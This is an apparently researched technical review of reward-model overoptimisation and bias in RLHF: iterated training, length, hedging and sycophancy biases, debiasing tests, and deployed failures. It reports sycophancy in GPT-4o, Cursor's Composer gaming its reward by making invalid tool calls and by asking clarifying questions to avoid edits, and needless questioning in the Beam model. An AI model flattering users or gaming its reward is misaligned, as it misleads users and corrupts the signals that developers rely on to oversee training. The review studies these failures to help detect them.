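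In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after the fourth it stayed positive.

Training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest pairs also clearly beat the first round, which suggests that fresh responses help even without a larger dataset. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

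Each round of optimisation should usually restart from the SFT policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting discards some progress, but it gave the best gold scores in their experiments. Their models were tiny, so the number of useful rounds may well differ for a large model.

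Some newer methods update the reward model throughout training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* adjusts it on groups of the current policy's responses, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also gives it information from inside the policy. These updates track changes in the policy more closely than occasional retraining does, but correcting the reward model's confident errors still requires new outside labels.

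### Signs to watch during a run

These measurements are more useful than the average reward alone:

| What to record | Warning sign | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and an independent score | The reward rises after the other score levels off | The false share of the gain grew from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600 (Wang, Du and colleagues) |
| Response length | Steady growth or a sudden jump | Average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens in the runs where policies stopped answering factual questions (Wang, Du and colleagues) |
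| Lists, headings and copied text | Far more of them than in the preference data | Copying from the source text doubled in summaries (Eisenstein and colleagues) |
| Rankings by several reward models | Less agreement than at the start | Agreement fell during training, most with a weak KL penalty (Eisenstein and colleagues) |

A falling reward is also a warning sign. When Zhu and colleagues used a general Skywork reward model to train a policy on their enlarged set of programming problems, response length increased sharply and the reward fell rapidly.

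Someone should also read responses to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, including simple factual questions and requests that the policy should refuse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests for the final model, and small versions are practical during the run. If several signs appear together, the builder can return to the last checkpoint at which the independent score was still rising. The responses written after that point are worth labelling because they show what the reward model gets wrong.

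## Biases that reward models learn, and attempts to remove them

Scoring two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature can reveal many of a reward model's biases before a policy exploits them. If the feature changes the reward but not the answer's quality, a policy can gain reward by producing more or less of it.

### Where the main biases come from

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces several biases to the labels. People tend to choose the longer of two answers. In two large collections of chatbot comparisons, a language model applying a preference for longer answers reproduced 57 to 58 percent of the human labels. This preference is partly legitimate because longer answers often contain more useful information. Annotators also give lower ratings to answers that express doubt and notice fewer factual errors in assertive ones. Agreement with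 the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people choose.

A bias towards one model's style more likely comes from the responses. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models wrote many of the responses in public preference datasets, so a reward model may learn to reward their phrasing. The origin of position bias is less clear. A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't favour the first of two responses as a model judge can. But its reward for a correct answer may depend on where that answer appears in the prompt's list of options.

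The table shows a test for each bias, using the question "How many legs does a lobster have?" The correct answer is ten.

| Bias | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The correct answer and the reasoning | One version explains every step at greater length |
| Confident tone | The answer "ten" | One version opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" |
| Agreement with the user | The responses "ten" and "eight" | One prompt adds "I think the answer is eight" |
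| Position | The response "ten" and the four options in the prompt | "Ten" comes first or last in the list |
| Model style | The facts in the answer | Different models rephrase it |

A small difference in reward can be reasonable, because a short answer to this question is better than a long one. A more useful test is to add a wrong answer and check whether the reward model still ranks the correct one higher after the change.

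### Five reward models under test

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is an Allen Institute model from the RewardBench 2 project, and the fifth is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small network.

For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem in a set. The team chose a correct and a wrong solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words, then had the same model expand the correct one to about 477 words. The other tests used questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

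| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is longer (points) | Change when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer (%) | Accuracy gap between first and last position, mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63.3 | 37.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
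| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58.3 | 18.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 30.8 | 24.3 |

**Length.** The DeBERTa model mostly rewarded length. It was at chance on the normal solutions but chose the correct solution 84 percent of the time when that solution was made longer. The four newer models penalised the longer correct solutions, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent. The team attributes this to overcorrection, because the developers had curated their training data to stop the models from rewarding length. This is plausible, but the team had no versions trained on uncurated data for comparison and doesn't describe checking that the expanded solutions stayed correct. The newer models' rewards still rose with length on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, so they don't penalise length everywhere.

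**Confident tone.** Hedging the correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the newer models had larger drops than the old one. When both answers to a mathematics question were wrong, the benchmark leader preferred the hedged one only 0.7 percent of the time, although hedging should have helped. A policy trained with this reward model could gain reward by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

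**Agreement.** The team tested the reward model that led the benchmark only on questions it answered correctly without a suggestion from the user, so an inability to answer them doesn't explain its errors. It still chose the user's wrong suggestion 31 percent of the time. When the user suggested the correct answer, it chose that answer 89 percent of the time, down from 100 percent without a suggestion.

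The newer models favoured the first option and the DeBERTa model favoured the last. This position bias varied greatly by subject. The model that led the benchmark had a gap of 24.3 points in mathematics and at most 3.1 points on the other three question sets.

**Model style.** Rephrasing an answer usually changes more than its style, so the team measured bias for or against each language model's style with correlations instead of comparing pairs of responses. For each response, it calculated the average log-probability per byte under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A positive difference means that the response is more typical of that model than of the others. The team then correlated these differences with the rewards for 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative,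 with some language models. These figures may overstate the bias, because a response that resembles a good model's writing may also be a better response.

### Removing one direction from the activations

The same team tried to remove biases without retraining. Its method assumes that a feature such as hedging corresponds to one direction in the reward model's hidden states. To find this direction, the team computed the final hidden state for hundreds of hedged answers and for direct versions of the same answers. It subtracted the average for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the hidden state of a new response, the corrected state is

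h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The term p · h measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and α sets how much of it to remove. The output layer then computes the reward from h′.

Suppose the output layer has weights w and w · p is −0.75, so the reward model penalises hedging. With α = 1, the correction adds −(p · h)(w · p) to the reward. A hedged answer with p · h = 2 gains 1.5 and a direct answer with p · h = 0.4 gains 0.3, so the correction reduces the hedged answer's disadvantage by 1.2.

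This worked well for hedging, where the average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero. For length, the Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, but the benchmark leader's rose only from 67.7 to 69.8 percent, which could be due to chance. Position bias shrank in some models and hardly changed in others.

Removing the penalty for hedging also weakened a reasonable preference for direct answers. On mathematics questions that the benchmark leader could answer, it had always scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one, but after the correction it did so only 60 percent of the time. A policy would therefore lose little reward by hedging answers that should be given with confidence.

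The best α also depends on the reward model. In another test, the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and whether it had ranked the answers correctly. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the benchmark leader. With α = 0.5, the benchmark leader's correlation stayed at 0.35.

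In the worst case, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The team accepted any loss below five points, which is generous, since only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards from 20.2 to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. In reinforcement learning with the same β, the KL penalty would then be nearly four times as strong relative to the rewards.

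The method failed for agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it cut how often the larger Qwen model followed a wrong suggestion from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also cut how often the model followed a correct suggestion on questions it had been getting wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For the Allen Institute model in mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent. A reward model should favour agreement only when the user is right, and removing one direction can't separate the two cases. The team argues that removing a single direction can't eliminate style bias either, because style has many sources and is mixed with content.

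### How a slight tilt towards agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. Because the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective weights each response by e^(r/β), agreement on a given prompt increases exactly when

average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses > average of e^(r/β) over correcting responses,

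where both averages are over what the starting policy writes. If β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. If β is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough.

Suppose a user believes that lobsters have eight legs, and the starting policy agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user 80 percent of the time. Labellers prefer the agreeing response in 55 of 100 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these labels gives the agreeing response log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 more reward, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β).

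| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of responses that agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93 |

Best-of-N can amplify agreement even more because it ignores the size of the difference. In this example, it selects agreement whenever at least one of the N samples agrees, which happens 59 percent of the time with N = 4 and 97 percent with N = 16.

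A starting policy that rarely agrees with the false claim offers some protection. If it agrees 0.1 percent of the time, training with β = 0.1 raises that rate to just 0.7 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also show that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of labellers choosing agreement over correction is positive. This average can be negative even when labellers usually choose agreement. For example, it is slightly negative if they choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine comparisons and 1 percent of the time in a tenth. The result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, although a second theorem allows for some misfit.

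To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic responses, the researchers used questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored these with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling from an ordinary policy made agreement more common as N grew, while on the rest it made agreement less common. The next section covers GPT-4o, the best-known deployed case of sycophancy.

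The researchers also derive the smallest correction that prevents agreement from increasing. It lowers the reward for agreeing with a false claim by β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in the condition above. In the lobster example, this penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the labellers' tilt and keeps agreement at 20 percent. Unlike removing a direction from the activations, the penalty doesn't affect agreement with true claims. But it needs a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a policy with this penalty.

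They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people label responses to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief may choose the answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but assigning prompts to other labellers is a sensible precaution.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Unwanted features often occur together, so penalising one can change how much a policy relies on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They tested it by training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct model with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the Skywork Llama reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

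reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

With λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The team trained policies with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and 600 steps per run. It then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open factual questions (TriviaQA), and asked them to state the probability that each TriviaQA answer was correct.

| Policy | Average length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy (%) | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) |
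|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60 | 56 | 81 |
| λ = 0 | 204 | 61 | 56 | 80 |
| λ = 4 | 188 | 61 | 52 | 82 |
| λ = 8 | 170 | 62 | 41 | 84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With λ = 8, however, the policy became more confident while getting more open questions wrong, and its stated confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, so a builder who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage and increased length by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the team capped responses at 256 tokens.

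Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes extra words and reward models already penalise it, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping it. Confidence did rise, which fits this explanation, but by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. The team didn't measure whether the reward model scored the policy's confident answers higher, or whether the policy refused more questions. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but not that the harm came from the policy switching from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent.

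Sycophancy didn't clearly change in these runs, though it could in others. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people who had described a conflict in which they were at fault. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour endorsement.

### Why a fixed test set can't show that a fix worked

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can always show whether a fix removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. This is because the score depends only on the responses in the set, while the fix's effect on a policy also depends on which responses the starting policy tends to write.

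The proof constructs cases that look identical on the test set but lead to different policies. Suppose that a reward model adds up a response's length, confidence and quality, and that a fix removes length from the sum. If β is 1 and each feature has a standard deviation of 1, removing length changes the trained policy's average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's responses. The same rule applies to quality.

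| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The fix worked |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | The bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The fix removed something useful |

Every row has the same reward model, fix and test set, so the test scores are also the same. In the published version of the second case, confidence falls instead of rising, because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another unwanted feature as substitution. The argument is the same whether confidence rises or falls.

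The proof assumes that training reaches the ideal policy and that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If the test responses did come from the starting policy, and β were known, a builder could estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each response by e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. The proof shows only that the cases it describes exist, not how common they are.

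A similar problem arises with a published length correction, which fits a curve to reward against length over all responses and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among the 64 responses to a single prompt, which best-of-N compares, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The correction made the selected answers worse for two reward models and better for two. Removing a direction from the activations improved the answers for four of the five and made them worse for the Allen Institute model. The papers on these two tests share several researchers, who left the rival method at its default settings.

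The team then reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from reward models or from policies trained on preferences. None gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. Five showed lower policy quality in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that policies improved but didn't measure the other unwanted features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure policy quality.

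Lamparth and colleagues recommend a test along these lines:

1. Use the reward model with and without the fix, either for best-of-N or for a short reinforcement learning run from the same starting policy.
2. Measure the quality of both sets of answers with an evaluator that is independent of the reward model.
3. Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in both sets, including the features that the fix doesn't target. Compare each change with its standard error.
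4. Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the fix. If the fix halves the rewards, the KL penalty has twice the effect.
5. Repeat the comparison with at least one starting policy from a different model line.
6. If quality falls, try a weaker version of the fix. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the fix probably removed useful information.

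Even a reward model that passes may have gained a bias in a feature that nobody measured.

### Correcting the data or the trained model

The simplest way to correct a bias in the training data is to balance the data. If the chosen response is longer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, dropping 200 of those 600 leaves 400 pairs each way, so length no longer predicts the label. But if many of the 200 longer responses were better because they contained more information, balancing also discards useful comparisons. According to Lamparth and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that balancing length this way reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

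A better approach is to add pairs that show when a feature should count. For hedging, a builder can write four answers to each factual question and rank them as follows:

correct and direct > correct and hedged > wrong and hedged > wrong and direct.

Training on all three neighbouring comparisons teaches the reward model to penalise unnecessary doubt but to prefer doubt to a confident error. Adding only the pairs in which hedging wins could teach it to reward hedging everywhere. Pairs that address agreement should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Making such pairs takes more work than balancing because somebody has to know the correct answers.

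Some changes to the training method aim to separate useful features from irrelevant ones without anyone naming the irrelevant ones in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the reward model's hidden state into two parts. Only the first, "causal" part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can carry. A second network is trained to predict the preference label from the other part, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original hidden state, so that the model can't discard information.

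Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better policies in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. The method's basic limitation is that its test of relevance is whether a feature predicts the labels. If annotators consistently favour agreement, training will tend to keep agreement in the part that determines the reward. The method is therefore better suited to removing accidental patterns than to correcting labellers' actual preferences.

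No study here compares fixing the data with fixing the trained model, using the same reward model and a full reinforcement learning run. For someone using a finished reward model, removing a direction is worth trying first against length and hedging biases, because it needs only a few hundred examples and is easy to undo. For anyone who can retrain the model, correcting the data is the better choice, especially for the bias toward agreeing with the user, where the right answer depends on facts that the existing labels may get wrong.

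## Failures in deployed models and how they were traced

Developers discover some faults in reward signals only when users notice them. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, flattery in GPT-4o and a tendency to mention goblins in later models. It hasn't disclosed how it built the reward signals involved, their training data or their relative weights. Each could have been a trained reward model, a prompted judge or a simple formula. The cases therefore aren't evidence about reward models trained on filtered and labelled responses in particular, but the checks needed to catch such faults work on any reward signal.

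### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

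OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

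Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Suppose that correcting a user's mistake earns 0.5 more reward than agreeing with it, and that each of three changes reduces this difference by 0.2. Correcting the mistake still earns 0.3 more after any one change and 0.1 more after any two. With all three, agreeing earns 0.1 more, and training can then amplify this advantage.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release:

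| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures included thumbs ratings, which were also a reward signal |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |

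The A/B test was the most misleading of these, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI could probably have found the bias towards agreement before training by testing the thumbs signal and the weighted total on pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. A short training run, with sycophancy measured by a judge that doesn't use user ratings, would have been a stronger check. Both tests need prompts like those in the conversations that went wrong, such as an angry user asking for support for a rash decision, because factual questions alone could miss that behaviour. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It hasn't reported retraining the model without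 the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company knows how much each change contributed.

### Rewards that made avoiding the task pay

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also turns users' responses into rewards for training its Composer model, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* and report two faults.

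One failure in Cursor's Composer model came from a filtering error. The training pipeline discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so nothing discouraged those calls, while failed attempts at a hard task earned a negative reward. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks that it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

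The other fault came from basing part of the reward on the edits Composer made. The reward couldn't penalise code that Composer didn't write, so Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, had a similar problem with its Beam model. Some of its tool-use tasks required the model to question a simulated user. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The team added two graders to the preference reward, one penalising unnecessary content and the other answers that withheld what the user wanted. It weighted each penalty by how often the grader's flags matched human labels. The needless questions became less common.

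Reflection also collects new human labels every two weeks on responses from its latest checkpoints. As the model improved, annotators' priorities shifted from coverage of the request towards focus. A reward model trained only on the early labels could therefore have kept rewarding extra material after annotators had stopped wanting it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that rewards are harder to exploit with real users, provided that the reward captures what users want. The faulty GPT-4o update shows how important that condition is, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

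### Tracing the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent. This didn't seem alarming until a larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation, which had three parts:

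1. **Finding where the words occurred.** ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor. It produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other settings combined.
2. **Finding what rewarded them.** OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited.
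3. **Finding out whether the habit had spread.** OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

The 76.2 percent figure is the share of datasets in which responses with creature words got higher rewards, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. If the words made no difference, about half the datasets would show an advantage by chance. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited. If it audited 21, for example, 76.2 percent would be 16 datasets, and 16 or more would show an advantage by chance about 1.3 percent of the time.

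The comparison also can't separate the words from the playful style that usually comes with them. OpenAI doesn't explain why its Nerdy reward favoured creatures in particular.

### How the habit grew and spread

OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. Reinforcement learning makes that word more common in the model's outputs.
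4. Developers use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model uses the word even more readily.

Suppose 1 percent of answers mention goblins and each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a mention by four. If each model starts at the previous model's final rate, the share rises to about 4, 14 and then 39 percent over three rounds. If the developer removes the habit from the reused outputs each time, every model starts at 1 percent and ends at about 4.

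A word can become more common in a model's responses without anyone deliberately rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between whether a response has the trait and the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. A word therefore spreads whenever the responses containing it become more likely on average, for whatever reason.

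Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were right 25 percent of the time or less, they had almost no effect by the end of training. The reward was accurate in every case, so correcting it alone wouldn't have prevented the habit. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking such traits throughout training, not only in the final model.

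The goblin case also prompted a controlled study of how habits spread between system prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. When they trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of answers with that prompt and 39.4 percent with others. Adding the original model's answers under its default prompt to the training data cut the rate with other prompts to 4.0 percent and slightly raised the rate with the training prompt.

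Habits generally stayed more confined to the training prompt when it produced internal activations further from those of the default prompt. But earlier training could undo this confinement. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Reused outputs could have a similar effect if they bring a habit into general fine-tuning data. The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though, so they are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't reported how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from reused outputs.

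OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes to the reward signal and data, so the evidence that those changes worked is incomplete.

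### Auditing a reward signal for one feature

A builder can make OpenAI's investigation a routine check:

1. Have the starting policy and the latest checkpoint answer the same prompts, then compare how often each word and common phrase appears. A list of suspects written in advance would hardly have included goblins.
2. Break down any large increase by system prompt and subject.
3. Sample several responses to each task and score them with every reward signal separately. For each task that has responses with and without the feature, subtract the average reward without it from the average with it.
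4. Average these differences within each dataset, and report their size and standard error as well as the share that are positive.
5. Score some responses again with only the feature edited out, as in the bias tests described earlier, to check that the signal responds to the feature itself.
6. Track the feature at every checkpoint, including under prompts to which the reward doesn't apply.

Step 3 compares responses to the same task because pooling tasks can create a false difference. Suppose six of eight fantasy stories mention goblins, and every story earns a reward of 3. One of eight tax answers mentions goblins, and every tax answer earns 1. Mentioning goblins makes no difference to the reward within either task, but the pooled average is 2.7 for responses that mention goblins and 1.4 for those that don't.

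The same measurements can help a builder decide which features need attention first. The Beam team estimates that the log-odds of a behaviour grow at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π),

where π is the share of responses showing the behaviour and g is its reward advantage, in standard deviations among responses to the same prompt. At equal g, the log-odds of a habit found in 10 percent of responses initially grow about nine times as fast as those of a habit found in 1 percent. The team measured both quantities before training and took the constant of proportionality from one earlier run. It reports that the equation predicted whether misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, and used it to reduce formulaic answers and unnecessary Markdown. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced another framework for measuring which training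 pressures make a trait more common.

### Checking outputs before reusing them

Before reusing a model's outputs as training data, a builder should count suspect features, compare their rates with those in older data on similar prompts, and read a sample of the matches. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, as goblins had, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Searching only for goblins would have missed the other tics, and deleting every response that mentioned an animal would have removed good answers.

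Preference pairs need a further check for rare features, in which the builder calculates a feature's win rate using only the pairs where the two responses differ in that feature. Suppose that 6 percent of chosen responses and 2 percent of rejected ones mention goblins, independently of each other. Goblin mentions predict only 52 percent of the labels overall, so a general test for surface features would barely detect them. But in pairs where only one response mentions goblins, that response wins 76 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that relied on this pattern would add about 1.1 points to the score of a response that mentions them.

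Word searches can't catch everything. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and kept only outputs made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these outputs, then repeated the process for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the model fine-tuned to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The rate fell to 55.6 percent after one generation and 21.1 percent after ten, but the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

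The setting was unusual because every generation started from the same original model, and the training adjusted only a small add-on to the network. Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite found that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The team also picked two of its three starting models because more of their outputs passed the filter. Still, failing to find a trait in reused data doesn't prove that it's absent. Builders should record which model and which reward signals produced each response, so they can remove everything from that source if a fault appears later.
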